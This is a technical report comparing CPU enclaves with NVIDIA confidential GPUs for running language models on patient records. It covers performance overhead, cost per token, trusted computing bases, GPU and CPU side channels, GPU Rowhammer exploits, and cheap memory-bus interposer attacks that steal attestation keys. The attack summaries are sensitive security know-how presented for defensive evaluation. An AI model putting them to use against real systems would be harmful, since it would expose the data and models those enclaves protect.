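SGLang, like vLLM, is a program for serving language models. The main reported figures are 1–3% for a well-configured system and 30–40% for one with stock software.

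Most of the difference on a single GPU comes from how the server copies new tokens from the GPU to the CPU after each step. SGLang normally starts the next step while the copy is under way, but in CC mode the copy has to finish first, so the GPU has to wait. With 64 simultaneous requests, the GPU's utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, and its power use fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was idle more often.

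The fix moves the copying to a separate thread so that the main program can keep running. It cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection. As of June 2026, the standard releases of the serving programs did not include it. A hospital that installed one of those releases would have had the 34–39% overhead with no sign that anything was wrong.

### One step, submission by submission

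Kernel submissions cause the other delay. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program, without serving software, and found that protection raised the time for one submission from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. They attribute the extra time, about 12 microseconds, to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU.

They then imitated one step of a language model, in which the GPU produces one new token for each of eight requests. The imitation has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus an output layer. They ran it first in eager mode, where the CPU submits every kernel separately, for a total of about 181 submissions. They also ran it with a CUDA graph, where the program records the whole sequence in advance and submits it as one item.

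| Mode | Unprotected step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, about 181 submissions | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 140% |
| One graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 4% |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in both modes. Since the penalty nearly disappears with a graph, most of it must come from submitting the kernels rather than running them.

However, the submission times do not fully account for the eager result. An extra 12.25 microseconds for each of 181 submissions comes to about 2,200 microseconds, but protection added 3,714. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to submissions and do not separately explain the remaining 1,500.

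Their other measurements suggest that submissions may take longer in a full step than in isolation. They describe 12 microseconds as a minimum, and they measured about 31 per submission on a machine with all eight GPUs in CC mode. An average of 20.5 would explain the entire increase. Each step also ends by copying a result back to the CPU, but that copy took only 5.3 microseconds in a smaller version of the test.

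The simple estimate works better for vLLM. Running a 9B model with eight requests at a time, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens a second without protection and 1,179 with it, so protection added 2.28 milliseconds per step. vLLM uses graphs but breaks them at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 submissions per step. At 12.25 microseconds each, they would add 2.27 milliseconds.

This delay stays the same however many requests are in the batch. Asad and Grunseid expect the penalty in this vLLM test to fall from 50% of the step time towards 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service. A hospital with its own GPU and few simultaneous users would be closer to 50%, unless its software used fuller graphs.

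NVIDIA has published results for the B300, a more powerful Blackwell GPU, using software versions with similar fixes. Its headline claims that protected GPUs reach up to 98% of normal speed. Its table for Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, shows throughput losses of 1.0–7.5%, with only two of the 14 results at 2% or less. NVIDIA also measured the wait for the first token, but the table omits it. The wait would matter to a hospital, because the model takes a while to process a long patient record before it can start answering.

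### Encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs

With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections adds overhead that software cannot remove. Asad and Grunseid measured it on four B200s. In an all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up their partial results and share the total, speed fell from 185 gigabytes a second to 156. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but it is almost 16%. The slowdown was greater for small messages, whose typical delay rose from 3.7 microseconds to 14.5.

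Users notice this less when answers are longer. While the model reads a prompt, the GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens at once, and the links are the bottleneck. While the model writes the answer, the GPUs exchange results for only one token per request at a time. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the overhead was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, 7.0% for 1,024 and about 3% for 2,048.

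Summarising medical histories, with long prompts and short answers, is therefore close to the worst case. The overhead also depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, which then have to combine their results in every layer. In one test, MiniMax-M2.7 had its attention layers split this way and wrote 256-token answers. Its overhead grew from 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 kept its attention layers whole, and its overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they do not isolate the effect of splitting, but the opposite trends fit the explanation that combining results across GPUs adds overhead.

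Using fewer GPUs can also help. MiniMax-M2.7 ran on four B200s at 94% of its speed on eight, with half the overhead.

Training involves more communication than answering questions, because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their results. On eight B200s, training steps took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. In a third run, the 41-billion-parameter model used an eight-bit number format and its steps took 24% longer. The headline range of 10–13% excludes this run.

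Before this hardware was available, researchers expected much worse performance. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common method in which each GPU trains a full copy of the model on different data. After every batch, the GPUs pass their corrections around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange requires 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption or decryption operations per GPU. Training GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, took 142 exchanges per batch, so with four GPUs, each GPU had to perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per batch.

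On four GPUs, the encryption made training 8.68 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL. Sending the corrections in fewer, larger packets reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

But NVIDIA had not released a driver for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits. Blackwell has dedicated encryption hardware in its links. The workloads also differed, since GPT-2 XL trained on one example at a time and did little computation relative to its communication. The B200 measurements are the better guide for anyone using Blackwell, but the emulation results are still a reason for caution about encrypting traffic between GPUs without hardware made for it.

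### The cost of a million tokens

A faster machine can still cost more per token. The cost of a million tokens is the hourly price divided by the number of tokens produced per hour, times a million. A machine that costs $3.60 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second makes a million tokens for $1. If a GPU costs ten times as much per hour as a CPU, it must produce ten times as many tokens per hour to match the CPU's cost per token.

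Chrapek and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for Llama2 7B, using Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for capacity that Google can take back). The CPU machine ran TDX on a Xeon Platinum 8580 with 128 gigabytes of memory. They found little benefit from using more than 32 cores, because memory bandwidth then limited the speed.

With one short request at a time, the protected H100 cost up to 100% more per token than the CPU enclave. A single request leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic circuits idle, but the customer still rents all of them. The difference shrank as the batch grew, and at a batch size of 128 the two cost the same per token.

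Longer prompts had a stronger effect. At a batch size of four, the GPU was 86% more expensive than the CPU, but doubling the prompt length made it 10% cheaper than the CPU. The CPU's cost per token therefore roughly doubled relative to the GPU's. This is plausible because reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, so doubling its length at least doubles the CPU's reading time, while a half-idle GPU has spare capacity for the extra work.

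The batch comparison used prompts of only 128 tokens, so a hospital with 1,000-token records would probably find the GPU cheaper per token even with small batches. The CPU is cheaper for short prompts with short answers, sent in small batches.

These figures also apply only to a machine that is always busy. A hospital that rents a machine around the clock but uses it for an hour a day still pays for the other 23 hours. If it has few records to process, the hourly price matters more than the cost per token, so the cheaper CPU machine may be the better choice even for long records, as long as it finishes in time.

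### Whether newer hardware and prices move the crossover

No one seems to have repeated the ETH comparison in print at 2026 prices, so the break-even batch size of 128 is a 2025 result. For a single short request, the GPU cost twice as much as the CPU, so its hourly price would have to halve relative to the CPU's for the two to cost the same.

Newer CPUs should help most with long prompts and large batches, where the CPU side was losing, because they do arithmetic faster. *DualPace* cites measurements of 20 trillion operations a second for AMX on Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors and 40 trillion on the later Granite Rapids. The ETH team used Emerald Rapids, the generation in between. The extra speed would raise the batch size at which the GPU becomes cheaper, unless the newer processors also cost proportionately more to rent. Older processors can also be good value. Chrapek and colleagues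 note that Sapphire Rapids machines cost almost half as much as theirs and were at most 40% slower, which works out to about a sixth less per token even in the worst case.

Better software could cut the GPU's overhead from the 4–8% in the ETH study to the 1–3% of a well-configured B200, but this would lower the cost per token by only a few percent, which is small compared with a twofold difference in price. The B200 with unmodified SGLang lost 34–39% of its throughput, which raises the cost per token by 52–64%. With that much overhead, the CPU enclave could be cheaper at batch sizes where a well-configured GPU would have cost less.

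The clearest change is in the size of model that one GPU can hold, which Chrapek and colleagues put at about 30 billion parameters for a single H100. If a model does not fit, the GPU has to fetch the missing weights from the CPU's memory for every token. The H100 they rented has 94 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of a 70B model take up 140. Fetching the remaining 46 gigabytes at 3 gigabytes a second would take about 15 seconds per token, while two Xeon processors could in theory read the whole model in 0.23 seconds.

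A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, of which CC mode reserves only 0.7, so the same 70B model fits on one GPU with memory left over. Asad and Grunseid ran a 120-billion-parameter model on one B200 by storing its weights in four bits. A CPU enclave was fast enough to run a 70B model only for work that could wait, such as summarising records overnight. Even for that work, it now has to compete on price with a single GPU that can hold the whole model.

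## What a trusted GPU adds to the attack surface

A confidential VM with a GPU relies on many more parts than an SGX enclave, and a flaw in any of them could expose a patient's records. The added risk depends on which parts an attacker can reach and on how well CPU enclaves have withstood the same attackers. Researchers have broken CPU enclaves many times.

### What joins the trusted computing base

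| Step | Parts the hospital must trust |
|---|---|
| SGX process | Intel's processor and signing keys, a library operating system such as Gramine, and the program that runs the model |
| Added by the confidential VM | A guest operating system, its boot software, and the chip maker's code for managing confidential VMs |
| Added by the GPU, inside the VM | NVIDIA's kernel driver, its unified-memory driver and the CUDA software |
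| Added by the GPU, on the card | The compute circuits, cache and HBM, plus four kinds of control and transfer unit with their firmware |
| Added by the GPU, at NVIDIA | The keys and certificates that identify each GPU, the service that reports revoked certificates, and the service that supplies reference values |

A hospital that moves from SGX to a confidential GPU adds nearly everything in the table to its attack surface. It drops only the library operating system, because programs in a VM can use the guest's. A hospital that runs its model in TDX on a CPU has already accepted the components in the second row, so the GPU adds only the last three rows. Comparing SGX directly with a confidential GPU makes it easy to attribute the guest operating system to the GPU, although it comes with the VM.

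The chip maker's code in the second row is the TDX module on Intel processors and the firmware of a separate security processor on AMD processors. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes the TDX module as amounting to an entire operating system, although it relies on almost no outside software.

The hospital trusts four kinds of unit on the card: the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor, SEC2 and the copy engines. NVIDIA does not publish their firmware. The GPU System Processor's firmware comes with the driver, so each driver update also changes what the hospital trusts on the card. Some boards also have a separate security chip from a third company, Microchip. A fault in that chip alone should not let altered firmware through, because the Foundation Security Processor's fixed code also checks the firmware.

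The hospital also depends on NVIDIA to keep its reference values matched to its hardware. On some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory, NVIDIA permanently switches off the bad channels instead of replacing the card. NVIDIA warned that this repair changes the measurements that attestation checks, so a genuine GPU could fail the check with certain versions of the 550 driver. The hospital would then not send its records, so they would stay safe. But it can't tell a repaired GPU from an altered one without NVIDIA's explanation.

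### What the host can learn from the traffic

A GPU also adds a route through the staging buffer, where the secrecy of the records depends on NVIDIA's software encrypting everything that matters.

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State, who reconstructed how CC mode works, examined this route assuming a hostile host. Their attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, can watch and alter traffic to the GPU, and can replace the GPU's firmware or move the card to another VM. They excluded denial-of-service attacks, which confidential computing does not claim to prevent.

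Their test server had two 84-core AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Each test VM had one GPU. The researchers tried versions 550 and 570 of NVIDIA's driver, and later versions may behave differently. They found six kinds of path between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host could learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Management commands and replies | Message headers and queue positions, which it might also alter |
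| Memory transfers with the GPU System Processor | Small blocks of driver data | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing |
| Fault reports | Errors such as a program reading outside its memory | When a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Pages moving between CPU and GPU memory | Control data for the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | The orders, and the signals that report completion |
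| CUDA | Records, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the header and the queue's bookkeeping data in plaintext. Gu and colleagues matched their recordings against 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. For longer commands, they could infer the type from the header alone with high accuracy. A host might also be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the bookkeeping data, but it could not forge a new command without the session key.

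Memory scrubbing had a different weakness because SEC2, the controller that erases the memory, can decrypt messages but not encrypt them. It therefore tells the driver that the erasure is finished through unprotected signals, which a host could tamper with. The erasure commands are signed, so SEC2 would reject altered ones.

The researchers timed all 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor during the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host that measured the delay could tell large transfers from small ones. These were the driver's own housekeeping transfers. Records and weights take the CUDA path, which the researchers did not time, so the test does not show that the host could measure a patient's record in the same way. The host has simpler ways to learn a prompt's length. *OTRO*,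 a proposal for protecting the step that turns text into tokens, assumes that the host can see the length in bytes directly.

CC mode encrypted the contents of commands and fault reports and, once setup was complete, the instructions for moving memory pages. The firewall also worked, apart from the 0.02% of register fields that remain readable and undocumented. None of the findings gave the researchers a record or a model's weights. In their conference slides, they conclude that CC mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

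That context could matter more to the model owner than to the hospital. Earlier researchers had reconstructed neural networks by watching unencrypted traffic on memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues think encryption makes this harder but warn that the remaining leaks could help someone infer what the GPU is computing.

They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. They note that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory scrubbing, whereas older drivers reused a key from another task. One of the new keys was not yet in use, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the erasure commands. They don't say that their report prompted the change. They recommend encrypting the headers and bookkeeping as well, and making transfers take the same time regardless of size.

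### Leaks between neighbours

A side channel leaks information through timing, traffic or power, without anyone reading the protected data. Recent studies of GPU side channels have mostly looked at what one customer can learn about another on the same machine.

NVIDIA's GH200 joins an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. It counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory and moves busy regions to the GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) showed that this feature leaks information between customers. A GH200 can be divided into partitions that are supposed to be isolated from one another, but they share the counters and the driver that moves the memory. An ordinary program in one partition could therefore detect activity in another from delays in moving its own data.

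The attacker did not need administrator rights. One version of the attack identified which of ten GPU programs a neighbour was running with 94% accuracy. Another told language models apart about 90% of the time. It also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but did not recover the text.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it did not consider them a security issue. It called the leakage coarse-grained and said that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, which on the GH200 also connects the CPU to the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink connection. The leak is coarse, but a prompt's length can still be sensitive if it helps identify a standard form or a known type of request.

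*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a leak between customers using separate GPUs in one server. The attacker's and victim's GPUs exchanged data with the CPU's memory through the same memory controller. When the victim's model wrote to many different pages of that memory, the attacker's reads took slightly longer, and the length of the slowdown showed how long the model had been writing its answer.

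The attacker's estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. If a model's refusals were reliably shorter than its answers, the attacker could also detect refusals, which reveal something about the prompt. Balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and answers equal weight however many there are of each, was up to 95.5%.

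The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim programs, usually because the attacker could not separate one request from the next. It also needs a model that keeps part of its data in the CPU's memory and writes to it steadily. When Song and colleagues tried a production set-up combining vLLM with a separate cache, the traffic came in bursts and leaked too little to use. Two defences reduced the attacker to guessing: placing the customers on separate memory controllers, and making the victim's pattern of memory use look uniform.

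Neither *PAGE404* nor the shared-memory study tested CC mode. *PAGE404* assumes that customers run in containers sharing one driver, whereas a confidential VM has its own. The shared-memory study is harder to dismiss, because a GPU in CC mode still sends encrypted data through the host's memory, and encryption does not hide that data is moving. It is unknown whether that signal would be strong enough for an attack.

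Sharing a GPU with other users at the same time is riskier still. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, studied the unit that fetches data for GPU programs on the V100, A100 and H100. They recovered a full encryption key from the time an encryption program took to run. In separate tests with two users' programs running side by side on one GPU, one program could slow the other's matrix multiplication by up to 563 times on the H100, and two cooperating programs could secretly exchange 44 million bits a second. These tests did not use CC mode either. A hospital with a whole GPU to itself would not have another user's program running alongside its own.

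### Rowhammer and the GPU's memory

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing one row of memory rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from nearby rows until some of their bits flip. An attacker can use this to change data they have no permission to modify. Researchers have known of the effect in CPU memory for over a decade, but they first demonstrated it on NVIDIA GPUs in 2025.

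*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, a kind of memory that sits outside the GPU package. The first attack flipped only a few bits and used them to damage a neural network's accuracy. Later attacks did much more:

| Attack | Error correction on the GPU | What an ordinary GPU program could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | Off | Damage another program's model |
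| GPUBreach, 2026 | Off | Read and change all GPU memory, including another program's weights, then take over the host |
| GPUThor, 2026 | On | Crash the GPU or take over the host |

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the tables that record which parts of GPU memory each program may use. They could then access all of that memory and steal secret encryption keys and a language model's weights. They also took control of the host through NVIDIA's driver. The host had an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device may use, but the driver trusted data that the GPU was allowed to write. For the trusted-GPU design, limiting the GPU's access to memory may therefore not be enough if the driver trusts whatever the GPU writes there.

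NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated it by causing far more flips than earlier attacks. They counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four workstation GPU models with error correction off, up to 500 times the previous best. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour and gained full control of the host.

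They reported this to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA published a notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among American research institutions, NVIDIA now advises operators to combine error correction with an IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review how they share GPUs. For higher assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products.

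Those products mostly use HBM, and nobody appears to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM, but the evidence that HBM is safe is thin. GPUThor tested one such GPU, an A30 with the older HBM2, and found no bit flips. In 2025, The Hacker News reported that the H100 was not affected because its memory chips have built-in error correction. GPUThor cautions that this kind of correction can still fail when several bits flip together. GPUBreach notes that an earlier NVIDIA notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that might be affected.

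None of these attacks targeted CC mode. They all require the attacker to run a program on the victim's GPU, which an outsider cannot do if the GPU belongs to the hospital's VM alone. EGI SVG (2026), a security group for European research computing, likewise advises operators not to share vulnerable GPUs among customers. Rowhammer does not give the CPU-only design an advantage either, because researchers have flipped bits in DDR5, the memory in current servers, even with built-in error correction.

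### The record of CPU enclaves

The CPU-only design would be a safe baseline if software attacks on CPU enclaves were rare, but researchers have published a long series of them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, reviews the best-known attacks on SGX. Gu and colleagues list many of those on confidential VMs. The table gives examples from both:

| Attack | Target | What the attacker exploited |
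|---|---|---|
| Controlled-channel attacks | SGX | The pattern of page faults, which the operating system handles |
| Foreshadow | SGX | Instructions that the processor runs early and then discards |
| SgxPectre | SGX | The processor's guesses about which instructions come next |
| TDXdown, 2024 | TDX | Stopping the VM after each instruction, and counting instructions |
| TDXploit, 2025 | TDX | Similar stops, and traces left in the processor's cache |
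| TELESCOPE, 2026 | TDX | Performance counters on a neighbouring core |
| Heckler and WeSee, 2024 | SEV-SNP | False interrupts, the signals that make an operating system pause and respond |
| CacheWarp, 2024 | SEV-SNP | Returning selected data to an earlier state |
| CounterSEVeillance, 2025 | SEV-SNP | Performance counters |

Most of these attackers control the host, which a TEE is supposed to withstand. The attacks usually broke the assumption that an enclave is isolated once outsiders can't read its memory. An enclave still shares caches, cores and timing with the host, and the host decides when it runs. Foreshadow went beyond leaking one program's data and recovered the enclave's own keys.

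*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) also cites T-Time, another timing attack on TDX, and a 2025 study of a remote attack on SGX and TDX that exploits their power use. Gu and colleagues say that the flaws in confidential VMs require timely updates to firmware and microcode (low-level code inside the processor). A hospital therefore has to check that its cloud company has installed these updates.

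TDXRay, a 2026 attack on TDX, is the most relevant to language models. *OTRO* describes how it works. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in large tables. The host cannot read the tables, but it can observe which small blocks of memory the tokenizer uses. The tables stay in the same place while the server runs, so the sequence of blocks reveals the text. The attack reconstructed prompts with more than 90% similarity to the originals, across several families of models, while all of the VM's memory remained encrypted.

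The tokenizer's memory accesses would expose a patient's record to the host with or without a GPU, because the tokenizer runs on the CPU in both cases. Moving it to the GPU would hide those accesses, but *OTRO* found that this made it 632 times slower. The usual defence is to disguise every lookup, for which *TDXRay* measured slowdowns of 53 to 369 times. *OTRO* instead keeps several shuffled copies of the lookup tables and refreshes some while using others. On a TDX machine with an H100, users waited no longer than usual for the first token on prompts of realistic length. The host could still learn roughly how long the prompt was.

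The designs differ after the tokenizer. In the CPU-only design, the host can also observe which memory the model uses. Most of the model's work is matrix multiplication, which follows nearly the same steps for every prompt and so should reveal less than the tokenizer's lookups. But *When Agents Handle Secrets* points out that nobody had systematically studied leaks from attention or the key-value cache inside a TEE. With a protected GPU, the host can't observe the model's memory accesses.

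### Is a larger trusted base less safe?

Many security engineers prefer a small TCB because more code usually means more mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer SGX if everything else is equal. The comparison with a GPU also depends on whether attackers can reach the extra code, whether anyone can inspect that code, and whether attackers share the hardware.

TCB size alone predicts little about the attacks on CPU enclaves. Foreshadow broke SGX, which has the smallest TCB of the designs, through a processor flaw that a shorter enclave program would not have fixed. TDXRay exploits the tokenizer, which any service that accepts text must run somewhere. The attacks with false interrupts better support the traditional argument for a small TCB, because they work by making a guest operating system respond to signals from an untrusted hypervisor, and an SGX process has no guest operating system.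 But that weakness comes from the confidential VM, so removing the GPU would not fix it.

The GPU adds 1,588 command types to the attack surface, and a mistake in any of them could be serious. But the host can't write a valid command without the session key, so it can reach most of that code only indirectly. The headers and completion signals are much smaller, yet they are more exposed because the host can read them and sometimes change them.

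A GPU can also reduce risk by moving work off an exposed CPU. Suppose a hospital running everything in a confidential VM has a 10% chance of losing its records to a software attack in a given year. Adding a GPU with an independent 5% chance of failure would raise the risk to 14.5%. But if moving the model off the CPU cut the VM's own risk to 4%, the total would be 8.8%, making the system safer despite its larger TCB. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. TDXRay suggests that the benefit may be small unless the operator protects the tokenizer separately, because tokenization, the most revealing step, stays on the CPU.

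The GPU's clearest advantage is that a protected GPU normally belongs to one VM, whereas a confidential VM's processor is shared with the host and often with other customers. The attacker therefore has no program running on the GPU, which rules out most published GPU attacks unless the attacker first breaks into the VM. Gu and colleagues warn that these attacks become critical in that case. The advantage may not last, because one of the NVIDIA patents they cite covers dividing a confidential GPU among several users.

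Exclusive use also protects less when a company serves many customers through one model, because the hospital's prompts then share a batch with other customers' prompts in the same VM and program. The hardware still keeps the host out, but isolation between customers depends entirely on the serving software.

Closed code is the strongest argument against the GPU. Intel let outsiders review the TDX module, and Google published a review in 2023. In the 2026 assessment, reviewers found bugs in a newer version and built working exploits to test them on real hardware. They also tried using Google's Gemini model to search for flaws, which was easy because the module's code is nearly self-contained. Finding bugs this way gives Intel the chance to fix them. Gu and colleagues had no comparable access to the GPU's firmware or to CUDA.

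The difference is one of degree, since customers can't inspect the inside of an Intel or AMD processor either. Still, the short list of known weaknesses in CC mode is weak evidence that it is safer than a CPU enclave. Researchers have had more than a decade to attack SGX, since Intel released a programming reference for it in 2014. CC mode is much newer, and its most important data path is closed to them.

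## Physical access and the limits of attestation

Someone who can open a server can attack it in ways that a hostile hypervisor cannot. The CPU-only and trusted-GPU designs both rely on the CPU to encrypt the memory outside the chip and protect the keys that sign attestation reports. Adding a trusted GPU does not end this reliance, because the patient's record still passes through the confidential VM's memory on its way to the GPU, and the hospital still needs the CPU's report to know that the VM is genuine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated these protections with cheap equipment.

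### Why repeated ciphertext leaks

All three attacks exploit the deterministic encryption of server memory. As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), the ciphertext depends on both the data and the memory address, so writing the same data to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose an enclave processes one patient after another in the same part of memory, and one block there holds either "smoker" or "non-smoker". Someone recording the memory traffic sees the ciphertext 7F for some patients and A2 for others. They can't decrypt either value, but they can tell which patients have the same answer. If they know that one of the 7F patients smokes, they know that all of them do. Repetition can also reveal a secret key, because the values a program writes while using the key depend on it.

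The second weakness is replay. If a patient withdraws consent and the enclave changes a stored "yes" to "no", an attacker can make the enclave read "yes" again by restoring the old ciphertext. The processor decrypts it correctly and cannot detect that it is out of date. TDX stores a short checksum with its data, which makes tampering harder but does not protect against an attacker who only reads memory.

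The original SGX resisted both by using a checksum tree and encryption that changed on every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the encryption in current processors.

Programs can partly protect themselves. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports a proposal to store a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that encrypted blocks stop repeating. Doing this for all data would double the memory a program needs. The 7B model's weights would grow from 14 gigabytes to 28, and the maximum speed for one user on a Xeon Gold 6530 would fall from about 22 tokens a second to about 11. Using the counters only for keys and other small secrets would take far less memory, but developers would have to identify every value worth protecting.

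### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Researchers had tapped the memory of an enclave before. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that the addresses crossing the bus are unencrypted and reveal which parts of memory a program uses. Chuang and colleagues quote a cost of about $170,000 for the equipment in earlier work, which made such attacks easy to dismiss. The attacks of 2025 cost much less:

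| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | The server's memory modules | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | The server's motherboard, to a limited extent | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The memory modules and control of the operating system | Intel keys behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |

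WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all use an interposer. The first two only record traffic, while Battering RAM also interferes with it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, notes that WireTap and Battering RAM do not depend on software bugs, so ordinary security updates would not have prevented them. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues at Birmingham, says its team had already published a related attack in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to that attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM bypassed them.

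TEE.fail matters most for deep learning because it works on current servers. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The ETH Zurich speed tests used the fifth generation. Chuang and colleagues attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, which can hide a confidential VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus.

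The stolen Intel key came from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. Anyone holding such a key can sign a report for software that runs with no protection, and the hospital's checks will pass. The hospital would then send its records to the attacker, but it would lose only the records it sends. The software company would lose more, because its key server would release the key to the weights, and it could lose the whole model to one forged report.

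Secret Network, a blockchain service, shares one master key among the SGX enclaves of all its operators. Chuang and colleagues obtained this key from a single enclave without using a forged report, so better protection of the attestation keys would not have been enough to stop them. They worked on their own equipment, which matched the real services, so these attacks are demonstrations, not known thefts.

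An attacker may need only one visit to the machine. Goodin reports that a version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a briefcase and that the attacker need not reconnect it after obtaining the key. A search of the server room a week later would find no equipment, and the key would still work until Intel or the hospital stopped accepting it.

### A GPU report from someone else's computer

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU, by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. According to Goodin, they did not own a GPU. They tested a notebook for writing code and a front end for a language model, both built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running applications in TDX. Both programs passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran with no TEE protection.

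This was possible because the GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware exists somewhere, but does not identify the confidential VM using it. That connection depends on the VM's software, which sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and requests the report. As long as the CPU's report is genuine, the hospital knows what that software is and can expect it to have checked its own GPU. Once someone can forge the CPU's report, the software can present a report from any GPU. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers calling the confidential VM the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system.

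NVIDIA could make the GPU sign a statement naming the VM at the other end of its session. This is worth doing because it would stop an attacker from using someone else's GPU report. However, an attacker with a false CPU report could still connect their own GPU to an unprotected VM and read the records there.

NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls and controls such as those in TDX together reduce the risk to GPUs, and it promised more details once the research was published. It is unclear what NVIDIA has changed since. With the direct connection planned for Blackwell, trusted software on the CPU would check the GPU before the VM admits it, linking the CPU and GPU more closely. But the hospital would still learn of that check through the CPU's attestation, so a stolen CPU key would undermine the check as well.

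### Whether physical attacks should be out of scope

Intel says in its notice that it still considers physical attacks such as TEE.fail out of scope. AMD takes the same position in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations.

There is a reasonable case for this position. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that stronger confidentiality, integrity and replay protection would significantly raise the total cost of running a server. The CPU-only design would probably be affected most, because it rereads the weights from memory for every token. Large cloud companies also guard their buildings well and have much to lose if an attack on a customer is exposed. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) therefore consider it economically rational to treat the data centre as a neutral third party.

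TEE.fail also requires both access to the hardware and control of the operating system. A company can give these to different employees, so that a single dishonest employee has only one of them.

None of this helps much if the adversary is the data-centre operator, which owns the building, employs the guards and installs the operating system. HD Moore, who founded the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would say "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point". Goodin adds that the chip makers do not state the exclusion prominently, and that they promote TEEs for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. He also asks whether a government could compel a cloud company to carry out such an attack on its own machines. The company's reputation offers little protection against this, since it might have no choice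 and customers might never find out.

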